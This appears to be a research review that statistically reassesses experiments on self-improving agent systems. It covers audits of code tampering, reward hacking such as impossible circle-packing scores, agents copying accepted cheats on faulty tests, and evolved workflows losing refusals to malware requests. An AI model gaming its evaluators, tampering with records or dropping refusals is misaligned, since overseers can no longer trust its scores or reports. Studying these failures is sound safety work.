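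Sol wrote both edits in every pair, the tampered one and its counterpart, so an auditor cannot identify the tampered edit by learning to recognize Sol's coding style.

The harder of the two tests gave an auditor the whole change and asked for the line numbers of any tampering. These were the results for some of the models:

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Planted benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost of the test |
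|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real archives because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. It was much worse at explaining tampering than at detecting it. It identified the right role in 40.2 percent of the planted cases and the right obligation in 46.0 percent, counting undetected cases as wrong. Among the cases it detected, the figures were roughly 54 and 61 percent.

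Planted tampering may also be easier to recognise than natural tampering, because Sol had instructions to break a specific obligation, whereas a real edit may be ambiguous even to a careful reader. Wang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of Luna's reports on real changes, but the main paper does not state how many were correct.

### What the auditor reported

The next table gives the results for the real runs. A finding is one reported case of tampering. The number of iterations is an estimate from the published totals and averages.

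| System | Iterations (estimated) | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 130 | 84.6% | 1.12 | No lineage available |
| Hyperagents | 450 | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 141 | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 54 | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 115 | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues took the best agent at the end of each run, followed its parent links back to the first agent and counted the findings still active. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten iterations often remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow's runs lasted at most 20 iterations, and several of its final workflows had no findings.

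The kinds of tampering also differed between systems. Evaluation code accounted for 59 percent of the findings in Hyperagents, recording code for 30 percent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and execution for 42 percent in ADAS. These breakdowns are much less reliable than the totals because Luna often got the role wrong on planted tampering.

The marker-removal incident in the Darwin Gödel Machine should not be among these findings, because it happened in a side experiment and the audit covered only the main runs.

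### False alarms

A false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent sounds low, but it applies to each edit, and one iteration can contain many edits. Suppose that a change consists of ten harmless edits, that Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3 percent, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ = 0.48

so Luna would report tampering in 48 percent of completely harmless changes. With 15 harmless edits per change, it would reach the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63 percent without any real tampering. Matching Hyperagents would take about 20 edits, ADAS 29, ScientistOne five and AFlow three.

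These numbers give a plausible ranking of the systems, but some of the difference could come from the size of their changes. AFlow usually adjusts an existing workflow, while ADAS writes a complete new agent each time, which gives the auditor far more code to object to.

Zhang and colleagues printed all the code changes that led to their best Darwin Gödel Machine agents, so readers can check roughly how large the changes were. The six changes behind the SWE-bench winner contain 41 separate blocks of altered code, counting new test files, or about seven per change. If each block is one edit, false alarms alone would flag 37 percent of such changes. That is well short of 63 percent, but six changes from one successful lineage may not be typical, and a long block can contain several edits.

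The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many findings are real. If a change contains *n* edits and *t* of them are tampered, Luna should report on average

0.749 × t + 0.063 × (n − t)

findings. Setting this equal to the reported averages and solving for *t* gives the share of findings that would be correct:

| Edits per change | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 73% |
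| 7 | 68% | 58% |
| 10 | 51% | 36% |
| 15 | 22% | 0% |

If changes averaged seven edits, about two thirds of the findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine would be real. The paper doesn't report the average number of edits, so the true share could be any of those in this table.

The 6.3 percent rate is probably too high for ordinary edits. Sol's benign edits were designed as counterparts to tampering, so they tended to affect sensitive code. An ordinary edit, such as adding a line-range option to a file viewer, gives an auditor much less reason for suspicion. If so, more of the findings are real than the table suggests.

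Luna's errors may not be independent either. If ADAS's 1.12 findings per iteration were scattered at random, about 67 percent of iterations would have at least one, but 84.6 percent do, so the findings are spread more evenly than chance would produce. One possible reason is that a model asked to look for tampering tends to return one example, whatever it reads. Another is that most of the ADAS agents share a flaw.

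A second auditor would help distinguish these explanations. Claude Opus 5 could reread the changes that Luna flagged, and the cost of its benchmark test suggests this would be affordable. Running Luna on ordinary code changes by human programmers would be even simpler, and would show how often it flags tampering when nobody had a score to inflate.

### Bugs that meet the definition

The definition of tampering ignores intent and benefit, so a reader of the code can apply it without guessing at motives. But it also covers ordinary bugs, so even a correct finding of tampering may not involve cheating.

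Some of the code changes printed in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper are good candidates for an audit. One edit in the lineage of the best Polyglot agent helps the agent compare its own attempts at a task. The new code counts passed tests by searching the test output for "PASS" and "ok", and failed tests by searching for "FAIL" and "not ok". But "not ok" contains "ok", so the code also counts each of those failures as a pass.

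This bug breaks measurement validity, whether or not Luna flagged it. It looks like a simple mistake, and a comment beside the code recommends more sophisticated parsing. The bug has no direct effect on the agent's benchmark score, which comes from separate tests that the agent can't see. A later edit in the same lineage added better parsing for several programming languages but kept the faulty count as a fallback, so the bug remained in the final agent.

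The SWE-bench winner has a similar problem. When a conversation gets too long, the agent replaces the older messages with a summary. According to a comment in the code, the results of tool calls are kept unchanged "for accuracy", but the code keeps only the last two messages intact and leaves earlier tool results out of the summary. An auditor could reasonably report this as a failure of completeness, but the agent probably loses information it has already gathered, which would lower its score if anything.

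The high share of evaluation findings in Hyperagents, 59 percent, also needs careful interpretation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the official evaluator out of the hyperagents' reach, so these findings cannot be cases of agents rewriting their official scores unless that barrier failed.

Wang and colleagues count any code that turns outputs into judgments as evaluation code, and hyperagents wrote plenty of it for themselves. In the paper-reviewing task, one published edit records "reject" if the model's reply contains neither "accept" nor "reject". An auditor might well object that this records a decision the model never made. However, it is a common way to handle malformed output, and the official evaluator still marks the answer right or wrong.

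An invented default can raise a score without improving the reviews, for example if the default is to reject and most papers in the test deserve rejection. An audit of the code alone can't show whether that happened here.

### Whether persistence shows selection

Wang and colleagues show that tampering findings accumulate in the best agents and remain there for dozens of iterations. This pattern could arise even if selection ignored tampering. Offspring inherit nearly all of their parent's code, so a flaw persists until an edit changes the lines that contain it. A longer lineage also contains more edits, and therefore more opportunities for findings.

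The same explanation applies to flaws that enter early, because they have more time to spread. In the SWE-bench run, the winning agent had an ancestor from iteration 4, so any flaw in that ancestor would have had 76 iterations to persist.

Flaws can also spread by hitchhiking. The third of the six changes behind the SWE-bench winner produced node 24, which introduced a much better editing tool and scored 40.5 percent. Many later agents descend from node 24. They would also have inherited any flaw from the two earlier changes, even one that contributed little or nothing to the score, unless a later edit removed it.

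A better test compares rates. If selection ignores tampering, the edits in the winning lineage should contain findings about as often as all the edits in the run. The possible results would mean different things:

- **A higher rate** would be consistent with selection favouring tampering. It could also arise because successful lineages contain larger changes, which produce more real findings and more false alarms. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to remove the flagged edits and rerun the evaluator.
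- **An equal rate** would suggest that selection was indifferent. The findings in the winner would reflect how often the language models write such edits, and inheritance would explain why they persist.
- **A lower rate** would suggest that selection worked against these edits, perhaps because many are bugs that reduce the score or break the agent.

It helps that Luna doesn't have to be very accurate for this test. The comparison remains fair if Luna makes the same errors on winning and losing lineages.

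The printed changes for the Darwin Gödel Machine show six edits behind the SWE-bench winner and four behind the Polyglot winner. These two final agents average 3.5 findings each, which makes seven findings in ten edits, or 0.7 per edit, compared with 1.18 per edit for the whole run. At the whole-run rate, the two lineages would have had about 12 findings.

The winning lineages therefore had fewer findings than average, whereas selection for tampering would produce more. This evidence is weak, because if findings occurred independently at the average rate, ten edits would produce seven or fewer findings about one time in ten.

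Two features of the data also lower the winning agents' rate of findings relative to the run average. First, the count for the winning agents includes only active findings, not those that a later edit removed, while the run average includes every finding. Second, the average includes agents that the system discarded before they could reproduce. At most 121 of the 160 new agents in the two runs can have entered the archive, because only 51.3 percent of those in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. The audit covered about 141 changes, so at least 20 of them must have produced discarded agents. If agents that can't edit code have more findings, the winners' lower rate may come from the check that removes those agents and not from selection on the score.

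For Hyperagents, the published paper prints only parts of the winning changes, which isn't enough to calculate a rate. But it is possible to calculate the lineage length at which the winners would match the average:

| System | Findings in the final best agent | Findings per iteration | Lineage length at which the rates are equal | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.5 | 1.18 | 3.0 edits | 6 and 4 edits |
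| Hyperagents | 5.2 | 0.94 | 5.5 edits | At least 5 edits for two winners |
| AFlow | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.7 edits | Not reported |

The best hyperagents are probably more than about five or six edits away from the first agent, in which case their lineages have fewer findings than average. The paper prints parts of five changes behind its best paper-reviewing agent and leaves out any that didn't affect how the agent reviews papers. It prints parts of four changes behind its best robotics agent, and the file versions show that at least one more came between them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues released their full logs, so a researcher could count the edits.

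A researcher could also use the logs to estimate the selection term of the Price equation for the whole run, which would be a stronger test than comparing a few winners. So far, the audit gives no sign that selection favoured tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and inheritance would produce the high number of findings in its best agents even without such selection.

### The developers' own assessment

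Zhang and colleagues wrote that they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. This is compatible with the audit in which Wang and colleagues reported tampering in 63 percent of iterations, because they didn't assess intent, which malice requires, or run the agents to look for harmful effects. A test counter that mistakes failures for passes can meet their definition of tampering without being harmful or malicious.

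The developers were also looking for different things. They monitored code changes during the runs and read logs for signs that agents had memorised the private tests. They don't report checking each change for incomplete records or misleading measurements. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious on their software's public page than in the paper. They call overtly malicious actions "highly unlikely" but warn that the generated code may behave destructively because of the models' limited ability or alignment. The kind of flaw that Luna reported is consistent with this warning.

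Each result has a weakness that the other doesn't make up for. The developers' statement depends on people noticing problems, and subtle tampering is easy to miss in a long run. The audit systematically covered every change, but it can't distinguish a bug that wastes the agent's time from an edit that inflates its score.

The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered during its evolution, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. Tampering that only exploited SWE-bench would not have helped on Polyglot, so at least part of the agent's improvement was real, even if it also had flaws.

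The evidence for the Polyglot winner is weaker. That agent solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. When the researchers ran it on Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini, its advantage over the starting agent shrank to 1.3 percentage points. That could mean its scaffold mainly compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses, which would make the improvement less valuable but would not make it gaming.

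## Experiments on how often variants game their scores

A variant that memorises answers or exploits a flaw in particular tasks should lose its advantage on tasks not used for selection. Held-out tests therefore limit how much of a gain can come from this kind of gaming. But they don't protect against a trick that fools the scoring code on every task. For example, Node 114's removal of the markers would probably have worked just as well on new tasks scored by the same code.

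### Gains on held-out tasks

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, the starting agent scored 14.0 percent and the best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full benchmark, where the scores were 14.2 and 30.7 percent. The gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points, about 69 percent of the 24.0-point gain on the selection tasks.

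The full Polyglot benchmark has 225 tasks, including the 50 selection tasks, so the result on unseen tasks was probably somewhat worse. If the two agents again solved 7 and 19 of those 50, they solved 25 and 50 of the other 175. Their scores on the unseen tasks would then be 14.3 and 28.6 percent, a rise about 60 percent as large as the 24-point gain on the selection tasks. In that case, gaming that worked only on the selection tasks could account for at most roughly ten of the 24 points.

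The Hyperagents experiments used the same 50 tasks. Over five runs, the median score rose from 14.0 to 34.0 percent on those tasks and from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark, so 92 percent of the gain carried over. This is not clear evidence that the gains were more robust than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where the figure was 69 percent, because the final agents in both systems scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks. The percentages differ because the starting hyperagent also scored lower on the full benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent did not. With only seven tasks solved at the start, one or two lucky answers can change the percentage considerably.

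Transfer to a different kind of test is stronger evidence. Each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two winners also beat the starting agent on the other benchmark. When the researchers evolved an agent on Polyglot's Python tasks alone, it did about as well in the other languages as an agent evolved on tasks in every language.

In the robotics experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues selected hyperagents for writing reward functions that taught a simulated robot to walk forward. They then tested these agents on a different goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible, where a trick that exploited the walking test would have been little help. The median score was 0.372, compared with 0.060 for the starting agent and 0.348 for a reward function that directly rewarded height.

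The hyperagents' paper-reviewing result is harder to interpret. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71 percent, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An existing hand-built reviewer is a better comparison. It scored 63 percent, which is within the hyperagents' confidence interval of 59 to 75 percent.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A winner's score can fall on new tasks even if no variant has cheated. Suppose a system tests 20 identical agents on 50 tasks. Each agent always solves ten of the tasks, never solves another 30, and has an even chance on each of the last ten. Every agent's true score is 30 percent, but the best of the 20 will score about 36 percent on average, because the luckiest will usually solve seven to nine of the uncertain tasks. On a retest, that agent's expected score is 30 percent. The six-point drop is due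 to luck, but a held-out test can't distinguish it from a drop caused by memorised answers.

Repeating the whole run doesn't reveal the problem, because luck inflates the winning score in each run. In this example, the winning score would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot and report a mean of 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, which fits scores of 38, 42 and 42 percent. These results show that the improvement is repeatable, but not how much of each winning score was due to luck.

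If an agent reproduces because of a lucky score, its offspring inherit its code but not the luck, so they tend to score lower than it did even if the new edit has no effect on performance.

Noise is unlikely to explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. The comparison run that always edited the latest working agent also tested many agents, so it too could have produced a lucky score. It rose only from 20.0 to 23.0 percent on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0 percent on Polyglot. Many of its agents may have been worse than the starting agent, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of luck. But if picking the highest of many noisy scores were enough to reach 50 percent on SWE-bench, that run should have come closer.

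### Gains from extra attempts

An evolutionary run also gives the model many more attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether evolving the scaffold was a better use of those attempts than retrying the task. They gave each method a budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models. One version of the experiment let the methods use the benchmark's tests to guide revisions and choose the final answer or scaffold, and the other did not.

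| Method | Score without the tests | Score with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Revising the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The evolved scaffold did worse than five independent attempts in both versions. The researchers then evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using another ten, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after evolution.

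The results are too weak to support Wang, Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that evolution had found "task-specific shortcuts". The scaffold had gained only 2.1 points even on the tasks it evolved on, so there was little improvement to lose. The held-out scores come from two attempts at each of 34 tasks, and the changes for individual models, between −1.4 and +1.2 points, amount to about one attempt out of 68. The experiment shows no useful improvement after five rounds, but it provides little evidence about cheating or about runs of 80 iterations.

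The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out a game's rules by playing it. Revising the scaffold during play raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison agent had the same number of moves but could revise only its play. The researchers reported the best score for both methods, so choosing the maximum favoured neither. However, each scaffold adapted to a single game, so there was no held-out test.

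*Self-Harness* (2026) reports improvements on both the tasks used to find failures and a held-out set, in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But its system rejected edits that improved results on one set and worsened them on the other, so the held-out tasks seem to have influenced which edits it kept.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by scoring each task before the system could learn from it. Gains on SWE-bench ranged from 2.4 to 19.3 points, depending on which model ran the scaffold. Luck slightly inflates these figures because each is the best result from three editing models.

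### Vesper and the 26 circles

Unlike the experiments above, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) counts how often variants game their scores. It uses Vesper, a system that evolves programs much as AlphaEvolve does. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.6358.

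In Vesper, a coding agent receives its own copy of the parent program's repository, which includes the evaluation code. It can run programs and fix errors before it submits a candidate. After the evaluator scores the candidate, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates it flags as hacks cannot become parents. The second agent always ran on GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the smaller of the two models in the experiment.

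Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens, the units in which language models process text. The researchers varied whether runs used the detector and whether they had access to a database of earlier attempts, and they ran every condition twice. For each condition, the table shows the average number of candidates and hacks per run and the best score from either run.

| Model | Detector | Readable history | Candidates | Flagged as hacks | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
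|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 92 (16.6%) | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 338 | 26 (7.8%) | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 742 | Not counted | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | Not counted | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
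| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 90 | Not counted | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | Not counted | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

A score of 10 billion must be false. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's area of 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. An evaluator could catch these hacks with a single comparison against this limit. The researchers discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best valid results from runs without the detector.

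The 7.8 percent figure is close to a direct measurement of transmission bias. Flagged programs could not reproduce, so the detector had accepted nearly all the parents, and the agents had no history to copy from. GPT-5.2-codex must therefore have written most of these hacks from scratch.

The experiment doesn't provide the corresponding figure for selection, because nobody counted hacks in the runs where hacked programs could reproduce. Hacks should have spread quickly in those runs, since Vesper draws 70 percent of parents from the top fifth of programs by score, and each of its five separate populations holds at most five programs. If the rule applies within each population, a program with a score of 10 billion would supply 70 percent of the next parents there. Running the detector on the saved candidates would show whether this happened.

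Even so, the runs without the detector found valid packings as good as any found with it. Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved the larger model's results, but in their table, the model's best score with detection was the same without the history and lower with the history. The runs without the detector may have found their best packings before a hack took over. Each score is the better of two runs, so hacks may also have taken over only one of them.

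### What two runs and two models support

The impossible scores confirm that GPT-5.2-codex produced hacks in this set-up, even if the detector made mistakes. The exact rates are less certain because the researchers give no error rate for the detector, and their figures differ. The text reports 29 hacks in 352 candidates, or 8.2 percent, while the table gives 7.8 percent. The text may describe only one of the two runs.

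The difference between the models is also unlikely to be chance. The detector flagged none of the smaller model's roughly 376 candidates. The detector was the same small model and might have missed gaming in its own output, but the small model's runs without the detector recorded no impossible scores either.

The doubling from 7.8 to 16.6 percent is much weaker evidence. Candidates in the same run share ancestors and, in this condition, a history, so one early hack could influence many later ones. The sample is therefore closer to two runs against two than to hundreds of independent candidates. More runs would be affordable, since each run with the larger model cost about $391.

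### Copying accepted cheats

Agents with access to the history may have produced more hacks because they copied what they read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested copying directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code to fit it, so an agent that followed the rules had to fail or report the problem.

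Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that audited the archives in the previous section. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33 percent of these agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

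In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents wrote their own code instead of pasting the example, so a search for identical text would have missed the copying.

When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying by Luna fell from 96 to 68 percent, so the label mattered as well as the code. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a method that works. The drop in copying after a reversal supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

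Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within the same conversation. In that setting, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When fresh agents received only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 percent if it had not.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, when nobody posted warnings, cheating among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Cheating can therefore spread through such a network, but this depends heavily on the problem.

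### Whether a readable archive works the same way

Like Vaid's record, an archive that agents can read gives them working code and a sign that it did well in evaluation. In ADAS, AlphaEvolve and Hyperagents, one successful hack could therefore lead to similar hacks in lineages that don't descend from it. A Price equation based on recorded parents would count these copies as transmission.

Vaid's rates probably don't carry over to such systems. No program could pass Vaid's faulty test without breaking the rules, whereas most archive tasks can reward real improvements. The closest match is an evolutionary search on a problem with no solution, such as AlphaEvolve's polygons. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, but an archive has to produce its own. On the other hand, Vaid's agents were explicitly told not to cheat, while agents in an evolutionary system may only be told to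 raise their score.

It is unclear whether Vesper's agents could read the hacks that the detector had rejected. Ishibashi and colleagues describe a database of validated programs, but also one that records the successes and failures of past trials. If agents could read the rejected hacks, Vaid's reviewer experiment suggests that excluding those hacks from the parent pool would not have stopped agents from copying them. If not, agents could copy only the hacks that the detector missed.

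The history might also have increased hacking without any copying, for example because agents could see how the evaluator responded to different programs. Agents with access to the history used an average of 70,500 tokens per candidate, compared with 118,800 for agents without it. They may have put less effort into finding real solutions, or the average may have been lower because hacks take less work.

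Deleting rejected programs from the history, while still barring them as parents, would help distinguish these explanations. Ten runs with the deletions and ten without would cost about $7,800.

### Model capability and gaming

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from two models that more capable models produce more hacks. Two models can't establish a trend, and these two differ in generation and training as well as capability. The conclusion is still plausible, since an agent has to understand an evaluator to exploit it deliberately.

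The same GPT-5.2-codex produced no impossible scores when Ishibashi and colleagues ran it in OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. There it wrote each program in a single reply and could not explore files or run code. The highest recorded score was 2.54142, across runs of about 1,510 programs each, though some programs might have contained hacks that scored poorly. The extreme hacks therefore seem to require more than a capable model. Vesper's agents could read the evaluation code and test an exploit before submitting it, and hiding the checker also appeared to reduce gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

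Vaid didn't find more gaming in more capable models either. Luna, an inexpensive model, copied nearly every accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found the opposite ordering for different models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's training and the details of the task may affect how often it cheats more than its general ability does.

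Capability could also affect whether a gaming edit works once a model has written it. Lin and colleagues found that strong and weak models wrote about equally useful scaffold edits. The average gains from the best and worst editing models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the smallest editing model, Qwen3.5-9B, beat Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark. The models differed much more in how well they used the edits. When a scaffold supplied written instructions for a task and the model loaded them, Claude Opus 4.6 followed them in 76 percent of attempts and Qwen3-32B in 14 percent.

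The same would probably apply to an instruction to delete failing tests. A weak model might write that instruction into a prompt as readily as a strong one, but an agent that usually ignores its prompt would gain little from it. Selection would then have almost no effect on the instruction until someone ran the scaffold with a model that follows its prompt.

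## Experiments on safety traits that the score ignores

Gaming an evaluator raises the score, so selection can favour it directly. Other traits don't affect the score. A coding benchmark usually checks only whether the code works, so an agent's score doesn't depend on whether it would refuse to write malware or whether its working code is secure. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents a system (SICA) whose benchmarks measure only capability, and suggests that developers could add safety tests. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent with permission to edit its scaffold may remove safety restrictions written there.

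Unscored traits can still change during a run. An edit that raises the score may also weaken refusals, much like pleiotropy in biology, where one gene affects several traits. In hitchhiking, a separate edit weakens refusals and is inherited along with the one that raises the score. The editing model may also weaken refusals in every lineage, regardless of score, and an agent that learns from experience may change without any selection.

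### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four possible routes to "misevolution", their term for self-improvement that has unintended and possibly harmful results.

| Route | What changes | One result | Selection among variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's parameters, as it trains on tasks it has set itself | A small coding model's refusals of malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% | No |
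| Memory | The agent's stored lessons from past tasks | A coding agent's refusals of such requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | No |
| Tools | Programs that the agent writes or downloads and then reuses | Agents reused their own tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases | No |
| Workflow | The prompts and code that connect calls to the model | Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Yes, by AFlow |

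Only the workflow route resembles an agent archive. In the other three, a single model or agent changes with experience, and no variants compete to become parents. The tool result lacks a baseline, so it shows how often agents were unsafe but not whether they became less safe.

The memory route can go wrong suddenly. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them.

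Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, found similar drift from experience, again without an archive. Their agents could pay to use a tool that helped with hard mathematics problems. One model, trained beforehand to use the tool, used it on 57.3 percent of hard problems. After five rounds that also included easy problems, where the tool was a waste of money, it used the tool on 17.2 percent of hard problems, and its accuracy on them had fallen from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. Only the record of past rounds in its prompt had changed, not its parameters.

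### AFlow and the lost refusals

For the workflow experiment, Shao and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The workflows used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a workflow that just asked the model for an answer, and raised the score on the validation exercises from 81.6 to 93.3 percent.

The researchers then gave the first workflow and the best evolved one 160 requests for malicious code, which had played no part in the search. GPT-4o judged the replies. These are the results as numbers of requests, calculated from the published percentages:

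| Workflow | Refused | Successful attack | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting workflow | 58 | 87 | 15 |
| Best evolved workflow | 9 | 133 | 18 |
| Evolved workflow with a safety instruction | 21 | 124 | 15 |

The evolved workflow generates three answers and then asks the model to choose one, which AFlow calls an ensemble step. Nothing in the workflow looks dangerous, but Shao and colleagues think this step caused the damage. In their example, the model chose the most complete of three versions of a spam program because it best matched the description in the request. The step may favor more complete malware just as it favors thorough answers to programming exercises.

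A simple calculation seems to support them. If the model refuses 36.3 percent of the time and its three attempts are independent, it will refuse all three times in 0.363³ = 4.8 percent of cases. An ensemble step that always preferred code to a refusal would therefore reduce refusals to that rate, which is close to the observed 5.6 percent.

But the attempts were probably far from independent, because the researchers used a low randomness setting, at which a model tends to give much the same reply each time. If all three attempts always agreed, choosing between them would leave the refusal rate at 36.3 percent. Something else must then have reduced it, such as a change to the answer-generating prompt, which AFlow can also edit.

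The attempted repair supports the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues instructed the model in the ensemble step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions, but this restored only 12 of the 49 lost refusals. Either the model largely ignored the instruction or few of the candidate answers were refusals. Counting the refusals among the three candidates would show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how much selection contributed. If the ensemble step both raised the HumanEval score and weakened refusals, this is a case of pleiotropy, and selection for the score also spread the weaker refusals. But Shao and colleagues tested only one evolved workflow for safety. The low-scoring workflows may have refused just as rarely, perhaps because the model that designs them tends to write prompts that discourage refusals. Giving the same 160 requests to all 20 workflows would take only 3,200 runs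 and would show whether refusals fell as scores rose.

A large loss of refusals after an evolutionary run is not, by itself, evidence of selection. In a comparison in the paper's appendix, the researchers gave the same Qwen model a memory of past HumanEval tasks, with no selection among variants, and its refusal rate fell from 46.3 to 11.9 percent. They conclude that the model was more vulnerable to workflow evolution. Refusals did fall by a larger proportion with workflow evolution (85 percent against 74), and successful attacks rose more, but the drop in percentage points was slightly larger with memory (34.4 against 30.7).

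### Changing what selection rewards

A more direct approach is to change the target of selection and see whether safety follows. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) came close to this. In its system, which extends ADAS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes scaffolds that coordinate several calls to GPT-4o mini, starting from seven scaffolds designed by people. The system groups similar scaffolds and picks parents from the best in each group.

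It has three modes, which reward capability alone, capability and safety, or capability and harm. In the last two modes, a scaffold can become a parent if no other scaffold in its group beats it on one score while at least matching it on the other.

The researchers measured capability by the score on one of three benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They measured safety with harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, disguised to get past a model's defences, and a language model judged whether each reply was safe. The table gives only safety scores, since the harm score is 100 minus the safety score.

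| Selection rewarded | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Safety of starting scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Best on DROP | 72.3 | 39.4 | 17.8 to 55.6 |
| Capability alone | Best on MMLU | 82.4 | 58.0 | 17.8 to 55.6 |
| Capability alone | Best on GPQA | 41.2 | 43.8 | 17.8 to 55.6 |
| Capability and safety | Best overall, DROP | 62.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
| Capability and safety | Best overall, MMLU | 84.0 | 84.4 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
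| Capability and safety | Best overall, GPQA | 36.8 | 49.2 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
| Capability and harm | Most capable, DROP | 75.0 | 74.0 | 23.2 to 53.6 |
| Capability and harm | Most harmful, DROP | 67.7 | 18.4 | 23.2 to 53.6 |

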